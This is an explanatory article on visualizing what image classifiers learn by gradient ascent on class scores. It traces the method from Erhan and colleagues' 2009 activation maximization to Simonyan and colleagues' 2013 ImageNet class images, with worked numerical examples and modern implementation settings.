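# Visualizing an image classifier's classes by gradient ascent on the class score

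## Class scores, input gradients and gradient ascent on an image

Class-model visualization produces a picture of what a trained image classifier responds to when it puts an image in a class such as "bell pepper". The classifier gives every image a class score for each class it has learned. The classifier is kept fixed while an image's pixels are changed, a little at a time, in the direction that raises the score of one chosen class. The resulting picture is called the class image. The general method, activation maximization, goes back to a 2009 technical report by Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1000 classes from the ImageNet collection.

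### Images and scores as numbers

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. We can list these numbers as a vector x, so changing the image means changing entries of x.

A convolutional network is a function that takes this vector and returns one score per class. In the networks that *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes, each layer before the last few slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output and replaces every negative result with zero. Some of these layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last few layers instead connect every number in one layer to every number in the next. The entries of all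 these filters and connections are the network's weights, and training adjusts them until the scores match the labels of the training photographs. The weights are fixed after training, so the same image always gets the same scores.

The simplest classifier of this kind has a single layer, with one weight per pixel value for each class. An example in a Stanford University lecture (2025) uses a grey image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias, a constant added to the sum, is 1.1. The cat score is then 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same sum with the weights for "dog" gives 437.9, so the image scores higher as "dog" than as "cat". A deep network ends in the same kind of layer, but its inputs are the outputs of earlier layers instead of raw pixels.

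The score of class c for the image x is written S_c(x), and machine-learning texts often call it a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the scores into probabilities the network applies a last function, the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

The sum in the softmax runs over all classes j, so a class's probability P_c can rise even when its own score S_c stays the same. For example, if three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering only the second and third scores by one each raises the first class's probability to about 0.84. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues chose to raise S_c rather than P_c.

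### The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels

To raise a class score by changing pixels, we need to know which way to change each one, and the score's derivatives tell us this. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, defines the derivative by how much f(x) changes when x changes slightly, and the gradient as the vector of all the partial derivatives. A class score has one partial derivative for every pixel value, so its gradient, written ∇S_c(x), has 150,528 entries for a 224 × 224 colour image and can be arranged in the same grid as the image. An entry of 0.02 at a pixel's red value means that raising this value by one unit raises the class score by about 0.02. If the entry is negative, raising the value lowers the score.

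All this presupposes that the score varies smoothly enough to have derivatives. It does: Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, state that a neural network "computes a differentiable function of its input". (Replacing negative numbers with zero puts a kink in the function at zero. In practice the software uses the slope on one side of the kink and carries on.)

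The algorithm for computing the gradient is backpropagation, the same one that training uses. It first runs the image forward through the network and stores what each layer produces. Then it goes backward from the output, and at each layer it multiplies by that layer's own derivatives, following the chain rule of calculus. A network with two pixels and one intermediate unit is enough to see it at work. Let the score be

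S(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

and take the image x = (1, 1). Going forward, the inner sum is 1, the maximum is 1 and the score is 3. Going backward, the algorithm starts with the factor 3. The max lets this through unchanged, because its input was positive, and the inner weights 2 and −1 turn it into the gradient (6, −3). At the image (0, 1) the inner sum is −1, the max blocks everything, and the gradient is (0, 0). So the gradient of a network with such units depends on the image at which one computes it, and at some images it gives no direction at all.

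Training adjusts a network's weights while the photographs stay fixed, using the derivatives of the loss, a measure of how badly the network's answers fit the labels, with respect to the weights. Class-model visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, using the derivatives of a class score with respect to the pixels. *Lecture 20* (Krishna and Kamath, 2026) describes the same change in its account of pixel-level methods, replacing the question "which weights contributed most to the loss?" with one about which pixels contributed most to the class score. Any software that can train a network can also compute the pixel gradient with the same algorithm, by continuing the backward pass past the first layer of weights to the input.

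### One step of gradient ascent

The gradient points in the direction in which the score climbs fastest from the current image. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of it to the image:

x becomes x + η∇S_c(x)

The step size η sets how far each step goes. In *Lecture 8*, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) start from an image of zeros. They run it forward to get the current scores, run backpropagation to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, make a small update to the image, and repeat from the forward pass. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) start from a random image instead. They stop when the response reaches a threshold or after a set number of steps, and choose the step size by trial.

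The linear score S(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 on two pixels has gradient (3, −1) at every image, because the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. Suppose gradient ascent starts from (0, 0), where the score is 1, with step size η = 0.1. The first step moves the image to (0.3, −0.1), and the score becomes 0.9 + 0.1 + 1 = 2. The second step gives (0.6, −0.2) and a score of 3. After ten steps the image is (3, −1) and the score is 11.

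Two things in this small case also hold in the large one. First, the image takes on the pattern of the weights. The first pixel brightens, the second darkens by a third as much, and further steps only increase the contrast. A viewer can therefore learn something about the classifier from the image, since nothing else went into it. Second, there is no best image, because every step adds 1 to the score and the pixel values grow without limit. Simonyan and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a penalty on large pixel values from the score.

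With a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so it has to be recomputed at every step. It describes the score only near the current image, so a step that is too long can lower the score. The ascent may also not reach the highest possible score. Simonyan and colleagues claim only a local optimum, an image whose score no small change would raise, and a different starting image may lead to a different optimum.

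### Zero-centred inputs

Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, but the example above produced a pixel of −1. A negative value makes sense because of how people prepare the training data. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) subtracted the mean of the ImageNet photographs at each pixel before training, so their network's inputs were differences from the average photograph. They call such an input zero-centred. Zeiler and Fergus, who used the same preparation, give the resulting range as roughly −128 to 128.

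An input of all zeros then represents the average training image, a featureless greyish blur, rather than a black image. Simonyan and colleagues started the optimization from this input. Because the optimization works on differences from the average, they added the average image back to the result before displaying it. Otherwise, any pixel darker than average would have a negative value, which a screen cannot display.

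Suppose the two pixels in the example have training means of 120 and 110. Ten steps of ascent gave (3, −1), and adding the means gives a displayed picture of (123, 109), which is indistinguishable by eye from the average. After a hundred steps the picture is (150, 100). After a thousand it would be (420, 10), and the first value would be outside the range of an image file.

### Top-scoring photographs, saliency maps and class images

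Other methods of studying what a network has learned about a class produce results that are easy to confuse with a class image.

One can run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those with the highest score, usually the top nine. This works for an output unit or for any unit inside the network. The results are real photographs, so they are always recognizable, but it can be hard to tell which feature the unit is responding to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds strongly to a picture of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be responsible. Zeiler and Fergus found that the nine best image patches for one feature map in the fifth layer of their network seemed to have almost nothing in common. They then used a second network to project the response back onto the pixels, which showed that the grass in the background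 was driving it. Nine photographs can also be too few. Yosinski and colleagues found a fifth-layer channel whose top nine images were all human faces, but which also responded to the faces of cats and lions. And if no image in the collection contains the decisive feature, this method can't reveal it.

A saliency map answers a question about one given photograph: which of its pixels matter most to the score? Simonyan and colleagues introduced the saliency map for ImageNet classifiers in the same paper as the class image, and they motivated it with the linear score. There the size of a weight directly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to a particular photograph x₀ a linear function approximates it, by the first-order Taylor expansion

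S_c(x) ≈ S_c(x₀) + ∇S_c(x₀) · (x − x₀)

and the gradient takes over the role of the weights. To draw the map they took the absolute value of each entry and kept the largest of the three colours at each pixel. One backward pass is enough, and the photograph itself never changes. The maps contain usable information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, and got 46.4% wrong with a network that had only ever had class labels to learn from; the winner got 29.9% wrong.

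The class image is made without a photograph, by repeatedly computing the same gradient used for the saliency map as the image changes. In a linear classifier, this gradient is the same everywhere, so the two would hardly differ. The saliency map of every photograph would show the sizes of the weights, and the class image would show the weights with their signs. In a deep network, the two differ more. The saliency map is specific to its photograph and can change completely with the next one, whereas Simonyan and colleagues describe the class image as depicting the notion of a class held in the network and as "not specific to any particular image". Yosinski and colleagues make a related distinction between dataset-centric methods, such as finding the top nine photographs, which need photographs to run through the network, and network-centric methods, such as making the class image, which need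 only the network.

### Why the question arose around 2013

In 2012 the convolutional network of Krizhevsky and colleagues won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate that Zeiler and Fergus put at 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. They credited the revival of such networks to training sets with millions of labelled images, fast graphics processors, and better ways of keeping a network from memorizing its training data. These advances did not explain what the network had learned. It had about 60 million weights, which could not be interpreted by inspection beyond the first layer, whose filters act directly on pixels and can be viewed as small pictures. Zeiler and Fergus wrote of these networks that there was "no clear understanding of why they perform so well", and that without one, designing better models came down to trial and error.

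They also had evidence that visualizing a network could help improve it. Their visualizations of the 2012 network showed first-layer filters that covered very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between, and artifacts in the second layer caused by moving the filters four pixels at a time. They shrank the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and moved them two pixels at a time, and classification improved. However, their method worked from photographs and was aimed at the network's middle layers. Simonyan and colleagues studied the final layer, where each unit stands for a class with a known name, and asked what image would raise a unit's output. They could use an optimization procedure that was already four years old.

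## The 2009 method: activation maximization in deep belief networks

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted to picture what a single unit computes, in any layer of a network. Such pictures were already routine for the first layer, where each unit has one weight per pixel and these weights, called the unit's filter, can be displayed as an image. Filters trained on handwritten digits often look like pen strokes, and those trained on photographs often look like edges.

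A second-layer unit's weights can't be displayed as an image in the same way, because they connect it to first-layer units instead of pixels, and those units have no natural arrangement on a page. Erhan and colleagues considered showing the training images that activate a deep unit most, but they saw no good rule for how many to keep or how to combine them. They also saw no reason to look for high-activation inputs only among existing images when they could search the space of all images.

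### The two networks

They tried this on two kinds of network. The first was the deep belief network, which Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, had introduced. Its building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, a probability model with one layer of visible units (at the bottom of the stack, the pixels) and one layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. Given an image x, hidden unit i is on with probability

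P(h_i = 1 given x) = sigmoid(c_i + Σ_j W_ij x_j)

where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A formula of the same form gives the probability of each pixel from the hidden units. To build the deep network, one trains a first machine on the images, freezes it, trains a second machine on the first one's hidden units, and so on upward. The finished stack also runs in the other direction, from the top layer down to the pixels, and so generates images. Hinton and colleagues built one for handwritten digits with about 1.7 million weights. It got 1.25% of a standard test set wrong, against 1.5% for the best ordinary networks without handcrafting for the task.

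The second kind was the stacked denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder h and a decoder g, and training adjusts both until g(h(x)) is close to x for the training images. In the denoising version, the pair receives a damaged image and is trained to reconstruct the original. Erhan and colleagues damaged the images by setting a random subset of the pixels to black or white at random. The encoders stack layer by layer, as the Boltzmann machines do, but the clamped sampling described below cannot be applied to the resulting network.

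Training of this kind uses no labels, so no unit in either network stands for a named class. (Labels did play a small indirect part. For the digits, Erhan and colleagues chose settings such as the layer size by how well a classifier built on the network performed.)

### The objective

With the trained weights and biases θ fixed, they looked for

x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x) subject to ||x|| = ρ

Here h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j, which is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus its bias, before the sigmoid. It is the hidden-layer counterpart of a class score before the softmax. The norm of the image, ||x||, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

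The condition ||x|| = ρ keeps the activation from growing without limit. The linear score 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 in the previous section had no maximum, but among images of norm 1 it reaches a maximum of 4.16 at (0.95, −0.32), which is the weight vector (3, −1) scaled to length 1. Similarly, the solution for any first-layer unit is the unit's filter multiplied by a constant, because the activation is linear in the pixels. For the first layer, the method therefore reproduces the pictures of filters that people were already drawing, and the same definition applies to deeper layers.

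For a deeper unit there is no such formula, and the search goes step by step:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels and take a step in its direction.
3. Rescale the whole image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation hardly increases any more.

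Erhan and colleagues ran activation maximization from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. The step size needed some tuning, but one value worked for all the units of a layer.

In the two-pixel example, the starting image (0.6, 0.8) has norm 1 and a score of 2. With a step size of 0.5, the gradient step leads to (2.1, 0.3), and rescaling to norm 1 gives (0.99, 0.14), with a score of 3.83. The next two rounds give (0.99, −0.14), with a score of 4.11, and (0.97, −0.25), with a score of 4.15. Since rescaling keeps the norm at 1, only the proportion between the pixels changes, and it settles at the proportion of the weights.

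The procedure doesn't keep individual pixels within the range of the data. The digit images have values from 0 to 1, but the optimized images also have negative values. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting the values for digits to between 0 and 1 and got worse results. They also doubted that the restriction made sense, because they were looking for something like a filter, and filters have negative entries. In the two-pixel example, if both pixels must lie between 0 and 1, the best image of norm 1 is (1, 0), which doesn't show that the second pixel lowers the score.

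### Earlier work on inverting networks

The idea of running backpropagation into the input was by then more than twenty years old. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that essentially the same computation that adjusts a network's weights can instead adjust its input until the network produces a specified output. His example was a small, much simplified version of a network that turned spelling into speech sounds. He ran it backward to guess a word's spelling from its sounds.

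Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of Multilayer Nets*, developed the same technique for continuous multilayer networks in general. They minimized the squared difference between the network's output and a chosen target, noted that the result depends on the starting point, and listed feature detection among the uses. Linden (1992), in the Usenet post *Re: Network Inversion*, gave a short history of the subject, cited Williams's paper as the earliest he had found, and mentioned his experiments with Kindermann on handwritten digits.

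Erhan and colleagues cite none of this earlier work and describe activation maximization as new to the best of their knowledge. Its objective does differ from that of inversion, which looks for an input that yields a given output and stops when it finds one. Activation maximization has no target value, so it has no solution without the norm constraint, and it can be applied to any hidden unit. Nguyen and colleagues credit the 2009 report with introducing the problem under that name. The gradient step, however, was already familiar from Williams's work.

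### What the search found

The first dataset was an extended version of MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Random elastic deformations of the digits gave 2.5 million training examples. The second dataset contained 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from photographs of natural scenes, whitened to remove the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

Erhan and colleagues were most surprised by how little the starting image mattered. For most units, most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. A third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the pixels, so one would expect it to have many separate peaks. The researchers concluded that either they were "consistently lucky" or the activations of these units tend to have a single dominant peak.

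The nine agreeing runs are slightly weaker evidence for a single peak than they seem, because their starting images resemble one another. Each starting pixel is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so all the values are positive. Two such images are only about 41 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in 784 dimensions are almost at right angles. All nine searches therefore began in the same part of the sphere and could have missed a second peak on the far side, among images with mostly negative values.

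The pictures grew more complicated in deeper layers. On the digits, some third-layer units produced what Erhan and colleagues call pseudo-digits, shapes that only resemble digits. On the natural patches, the deep belief network's second layer had units that respond to gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), and the autoencoder's second and third layers had units for corners, among other things.

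Visualizing the second layer of a deep belief network trained on natural image patches changed Erhan and colleagues' opinion of the network. Its first-layer filters did not look like the clean edge detectors that people expect from a good model of such images, and the researchers admit that they might have dismissed the model on that basis. But the second layer contained edge-like and grating patterns.

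They also checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed each unit's optimal pattern into the network and recorded the output of every unit, making a table with patterns as rows and units as columns. They normalized each column to discount units that respond to very many patterns. The strongest values lay on the diagonal, where the pattern and the unit match, so the patterns are mostly specific. Because of the normalization, the test shows that a unit responds more strongly to its own pattern than to other units' patterns, but not that it is inactive on other inputs.

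A year later, many of the same researchers used the method again to study why training a network without labels first helps it learn from labels afterwards. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) trained a deep belief network on the deformed digits and found stroke detectors in the first layer, parts of digits in the second and whole digits in the third. The pictures looked almost the same after 7.5 million further updates with labels. A network trained only with labels gave second- and third-layer pictures that were harder to interpret, so the method was useful for comparing training procedures. The researchers also warned that one image per unit does not fully represent a nonlinear feature, because it leaves out the other patterns that strongly activate the unit.

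### Two rival techniques

Erhan and colleagues compared their method with two others. The simpler one, which Lee, Ekanadham and Ng published in 2008, draws a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters, using the weights that connect them to the unit. The sum usually includes only the filters with the largest weights. This method is quick, but someone has to choose how many filters to include (Erhan and colleagues chose 100 by eye), and the sum leaves out the sigmoid between the layers.

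The sum is closely related to the gradient. Take a second-layer unit with weights v_k to first-layer units whose filters are W_k and whose outputs are s_k = sigmoid(W_k · x). By the chain rule, the gradient of its activation is

∇h(x) = Σ_k v_k s_k (1 − s_k) W_k

The factor s_k(1 − s_k) is the slope of the sigmoid. If all the first-layer units are near the middle of their range, each factor is about 0.25, and the gradient points in the same direction as the weighted sum Σ_k v_k W_k. If a unit is at 0.99, its factor is about 0.01, and its filter contributes very little to the gradient. The weighted sum amounts to one gradient step from an image to which the first layer barely reacts. Activation maximization recomputes the factors at every step, so it accounts for units that have reached the flat part of their sigmoid.

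The other technique, sampling, needs a model that generates images, so it works only for the deep belief network. Hinton and colleagues had fixed, or clamped, the label unit for one digit to "on" and let their network generate images of that digit. Erhan and colleagues did the same with a single hidden unit. They held h_ij at 1 and alternately drew random states for the top two layers, each given the other. Every 100 rounds, they carried the current state down to the pixels to produce an image. The images are samples from p(x given h_ij = 1), and one can look at many of them or average them. The only setting to tune is the number of samples, but the chain of random states has to move around freely, and sometimes it does not.

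On the second layer of the digit network, the three techniques gave related but different pictures. The samples looked like real digits. Each unit's samples came in one or two types, so their average looked like one digit or two superimposed digits. The filter sums seemed to contain only parts of the patterns that activation maximization found, and were less sharp. Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximization, but they say they had no objective measure for comparing the three, so the preference rests on visual judgement.

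They also thought the two kinds of image complement each other. Sampling gives examples from which the viewer has to work out the shared feature, while activation maximization shows the feature and leaves the viewer to imagine which examples contain it.

### When sampling and maximization agree

There is a condition under which the average sample and the optimized image are the same. Suppose that with the unit clamped on, the network always generates one image, x⁺. The average of the samples is then x⁺. Activation maximization, for its part, looks for the image that makes the unit most likely to be on, because that probability rises whenever the activation rises. By Bayes' rule,

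p(h = 1 given x) = p(x given h = 1) · p(h = 1) / p(x)

By assumption the first factor on the right is zero for every image except x⁺. The whole expression is therefore zero everywhere else, and its maximum is also at x⁺. Erhan and colleagues add that the two results should still be very similar if the samples merely cluster tightly around x⁺ in comparison with the spread of images in general. (The argument is approximate in any case. Above the first layer, the network's output is only an estimate of the true probability, and gradient ascent may miss the maximum.)

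The assumption fails when the unit goes with several different kinds of image, and then the division by p(x) starts to matter. Suppose a model generates only three images, and the unit is on 20% of the time:

| Image | Share of all images, p(x) | Share with the unit clamped on | Probability that the unit is on, given the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

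Sampling mostly produces A, which is common regardless of the unit, while maximization picks B, which is rare but strongly tied to the unit. An image can therefore maximize the unit's activation even though the model almost never generates it.

This fits what Erhan and colleagues saw, since their samples resembled training images while the optimized images looked more like pieces of images. The researchers suggest that the pieces may describe the single unit more accurately, because a full sample also reflects all the other units that helped generate it.

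### The limit at 20 × 20 pixels

When Erhan and colleagues moved from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 patches of natural scenes, activation maximization no longer converged to a single optimum. Sampling did not help either, because the samples for one unit were now of many different kinds and their average was uninterpretable.

Erhan and colleagues blamed the failure on the variety of the images. The number of pixels alone cannot explain it, because a 20 × 20 patch has only 400 pixels, while the digit images that had caused no trouble have 784. They thought the methods might have worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple to model. For larger images, they considered it perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a deep unit, though they expected that convolutional networks would probably make good visualizations possible again.

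### A face unit in a network trained without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues applied the method to far larger images. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion weights, without labels, on 10 million frames of 200 × 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. As in a convolutional network, each unit connected only to a small region of the layer below, but units at different positions did not share weights.

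They wanted to know whether any unit had become a face detector. The network was trained without labels, so nothing in it indicated which unit that might be. They therefore collected 37,000 test images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random other objects. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and recorded how accurately an activation above the threshold predicted a face. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" to every image.

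Le and colleagues chose the best of very many units using the same images on which they measured its accuracy. This inflates the accuracy, but probably not by much. When they repeated the selection on the same network with random, untrained weights, the best unit reached only 67.0%. They also retrained the network after removing the training frames in which face-detection software found a face, and the best unit's accuracy dropped to 72.5%, so the accuracy depends on the faces in the training data.

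They visualized the unit only after that. They searched for the input of norm 1 that gave the highest output, taking gradient steps and rescaling the input to norm 1. (Their printed formula has "arg min", but the text shows that they maximized.) The result looked like a face. They did the same for the best detectors of cat faces and human bodies, which were right about 75% and 77% of the time, and again got recognizable images.

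These colour inputs had 100 times the area of the patches on which the search had failed in 2009. Despite this success, the search may still have had many optima. Le and colleagues showed one optimized image per unit and did not report whether other starting images led to the same face. They warned that the search can get stuck in a local optimum, and for the face unit they showed the optimized image alongside the 48 test images that produced the strongest responses.

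The labelled images were needed only to find the right unit. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a classifier trained with labels makes this search unnecessary.

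## The 2013 method: maximizing a class score in an ImageNet classifier

A classifier trained with labels has one output unit per class, so anyone who wants a picture of the class "lemon" already knows which unit to maximize, whereas Le and colleagues had to search for their face unit. Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximization to the output units of an ImageNet classifier, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Because each unit has a class name, a viewer can also compare the image for "lemon" with real lemons. Erhan and colleagues had no such standard for the image of an unnamed hidden unit.

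### The network

The classifier has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by three fully connected layers with 4096, 4096 and 1000 outputs. The final 1000 outputs are the class scores. The design follows the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, but with narrower layers. Simonyan and colleagues trained the classifier on the 1.2 million photographs of the 2013 ImageNet contest, blanking out random parts of the photographs to add variety.

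On the contest's validation photographs, the network's highest-scoring class was wrong 39.7% of the time (top-1 error), and the correct class was not among its five highest-scoring classes 17.7% of the time (top-5 error). A single network of the 2012 design had errors of 40.7% and 18.2%, so the class images come from a classifier that was good for its time.

### The procedure

Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image

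I* = arg max S_c(I) − λ||I||²

where I is the image with the training mean subtracted, ||I||² is the sum of its squared pixel values, and λ sets how much the L2 penalty counts against the score. With the weights fixed, the optimization starts from the zero image. In its simplest form each step is

I becomes I + η(∇S_c(I) − 2λI)

The term −2λI comes from the penalty and pulls every pixel toward zero. When the objective stops rising, the method adds the mean training image to the result and displays the sum.

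In the 2009 procedure, Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the image and rescaled it after every step. With the 2013 penalty, the norm instead settles where more contrast would add more to the penalty than to the score. Erhan and colleagues also ran nine random starts per unit, while the 2013 method starts from a zero image. The zero start gives the same image every time, so results are easy to reproduce, but a single run can't show whether other starts would produce different images.

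Anyone who wants to reproduce the 2013 images has to choose most of the settings. Simonyan and colleagues give no value for λ, the step size or the number of steps, and no stopping rule. They say they used backpropagation to find a local optimum, but not how they turned the gradient into a step. They don't report the score or probability that any class image reached, so a reader can't tell whether the network rated these images higher than real photographs of the class. They also report no run without the penalty, so the paper doesn't show how much the penalty affected the images' appearance.

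### The gradient of a class probability

They do explain why they maximized the score S_c: the probability P_c can also rise because other classes' scores fall. The gradient of P_c makes this precise. The logarithm of the softmax is

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

and differentiating it with respect to the pixels gives

∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k∇S_k

The sum is an average of the gradients of all the classes, weighted by their current probabilities. Since the derivative of a logarithm is ∇P_c/P_c, multiplying by P_c gives

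∇P_c = P_c(∇S_c − Σ_k P_k∇S_k)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the same expression can be written as

∇P_c = P_c Σ_k P_k(∇S_c − ∇S_k)

Each term of this sum widens the gap between the target's score and one other score, either by raising the target's score or by lowering the other. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering both rivals by 1 raised the first class's probability from 0.665 to 0.844. Raising the first score by 1 instead gives the same probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. At the original scores, P_c rises by 0.223 per unit of the target's own score and falls by 0.163 and 0.060 per unit of the two rival scores. These rates add to zero, so the rival scores together affect P_c as much as the target's score does.

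Adding a rival class to the two-pixel example shows the effect on the image. The target's score is still 3x₁ − x₂ + 1, and the rival's is 3x₁ + x₂. Both scores rise equally with the first pixel, just as two similar animals might share a coat colour. Ascent on the target's score follows its gradient, (3, −1), and mainly brightens the first pixel. Ascent on the target's probability follows the difference between the two gradients, (0, −2), so it darkens the second pixel and leaves the first unchanged, even though the first is the strongest evidence for the target.

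The other consequence of the formula concerns the length of the gradient. Suppose the rivals stay at 1 and 0 and only the target's score changes. The three possible objectives then respond to a small rise in that score at these rates:

| Target's score | P_c | Rate for S_c | Rate for P_c | Rate for log P_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.00009 | 1 | 0.00009 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.335 |
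| 12 | 0.99998 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The probability P_c changes with the class score at a rate of P_c(1 − P_c), which is tiny when P_c is near 0 or 1. If a featureless starting image gives all 1000 classes about the same score, each has a probability of about 0.001, and the first steps are about a thousandth as long as they would be when maximizing the score. The ascent also stalls once the network is almost certain of the class, even if the score could still rise a long way. Maximizing log P_c fixes the small first steps but not the stalling.

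### Did the probability really give worse images?

Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing P_c. They report only that the results "were not visually prominent" and take this as confirmation of their reasoning. They did not publish these images, and the penalty could also explain the result. P_c − λ||I||² is above zero at the zero image, so if every step raises it, λ||I||² must stay below P_c, which cannot exceed 1. A score has no such limit, and if it rises by 25, the same λ allows a sum of squares up to 25 times as large, or five times the contrast. Simonyan and colleagues do not say whether they chose a smaller λ for P_c. If they kept the same one, the images might have come out faint regardless of the rival classes' scores.

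In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an online article on the method, Olah and colleagues also report that, in their experience, optimizing scores gives better-looking images than optimizing probabilities. They are less sure of the reason. They call the explanation about rival classes the standard one, but suggest that it may just be harder to optimize through the softmax. People who construct adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong) had already run into this difficulty and used a logarithmic form of the objective to get around it. Olah and colleagues tried this too, but it did not seem better than optimizing the raw probability.

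That failure supports the standard explanation. The gradients of P_c and log P_c point in the same direction and differ only in length. The logarithm therefore helps an ascent that is stuck at a low probability, but it doesn't change how much of each step goes into lowering the rival classes' scores. If slow progress at the start had been the whole problem, the logarithm should have helped. The evidence is thin, because Olah and colleagues describe an impression from practice and give no measurements.

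Using the class scores before the softmax, as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013, is still common. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) does so for the same reason. The networks in that paper include ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of sliding filters across it.

### The case for the probability

A drawback of maximizing the score is that it can also raise the scores of similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image optimized for "hartebeest", which is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too because the two antelopes look alike. Another class's score can even end up higher than the target's. The image may then fail to show what distinguishes a hartebeest. To produce an image that activates one unit but not those of similar classes, they suggest maximizing the softmax or its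 logarithm. In the two-pixel example, this means preferring the image with the dark second pixel.

Montavon, Samek and Müller define a class's prototype in this way in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), as the image that maximizes log P_c(x) − λ||x||². Probability theory supports the logarithm here. If p(x) is the probability of an image x before anyone asks about its class, then

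log P_c(x) + log p(x) = log p(x, c)

and the maximum on the left is the image that is most probable together with the class c. The penalty stands in for log p(x), but a sum of squared pixel values is a very crude model of what photographs look like. Olah and colleagues accordingly make an exception for strong priors learned from real images. With such a prior, they write, the probability can be a very principled thing to optimize.

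*DAM* (2024) compares all three objectives on classifiers of 3D shapes. Its prior is a diffusion model, which generates shapes by removing noise step by step. On a scale starting at 1 that measures how representative and varied the results were, log P_c reached 1.78, compared with 1.13 for P_c and 1.05 for the class score. But generation succeeded only 61.5% of the time with log P_c, compared with at least 99% for each of the other two. In the "airplane" example, the class score gave shapes with more outliers and P_c gave malformed ones.

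These results depend on a prior that keeps every candidate close to a real shape, so they provide little evidence about optimizing a pixel image with only an L2 penalty. In that setting, maximizing the class score has worked better in practice than maximizing the class probability. A user can still compute all the probabilities for the finished image to check whether a similar class has a higher probability than the target.

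### A modern recipe

Torchbearer, a library for training neural networks in PyTorch, includes the 2013 method as a ready-made function. The example in torchbearer's *Visualising CNNs* uses VGG16, a publicly available pretrained ImageNet classifier. The image is 500 × 500 pixels, the optimization runs for 128 steps, and λ, which the library calls "decay", is 0.002. The user chooses the class by its number, such as 951 for "lemon". According to torchbearer's documentation, the image starts at zero.

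An exercise in Stanford's course on neural networks for images teaches the same method, and Georgia Tech has reused the exercise in one of its own courses. It uses SqueezeNet, a network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. *Class Visualization*, a worked solution, starts from random pixels and takes 100 steps. Unlike the 2013 method, it also shifts the image by up to 16 pixels before each step and blurs it every ten steps. A third version, *Appendix*, comes from a set of online notes and uses VGG16 again.

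| Recipe | Start | Steps | Step size | Penalty setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | zeros | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| torchbearer | zeros | 128 | library default | 0.002 |
| *Class Visualization* | random | 100 | 25 | 0.001 |
| *Appendix* | random | 200 | 5 | 0.1 |

**Penalty strength.** If λ is too small, the image is noisy and has extreme colours. Torchbearer's stated reason for including the penalty is to prevent this noise. If λ is too large, the image is an almost uniform grey, because no pattern raises the score by more than its contrast adds to the penalty.

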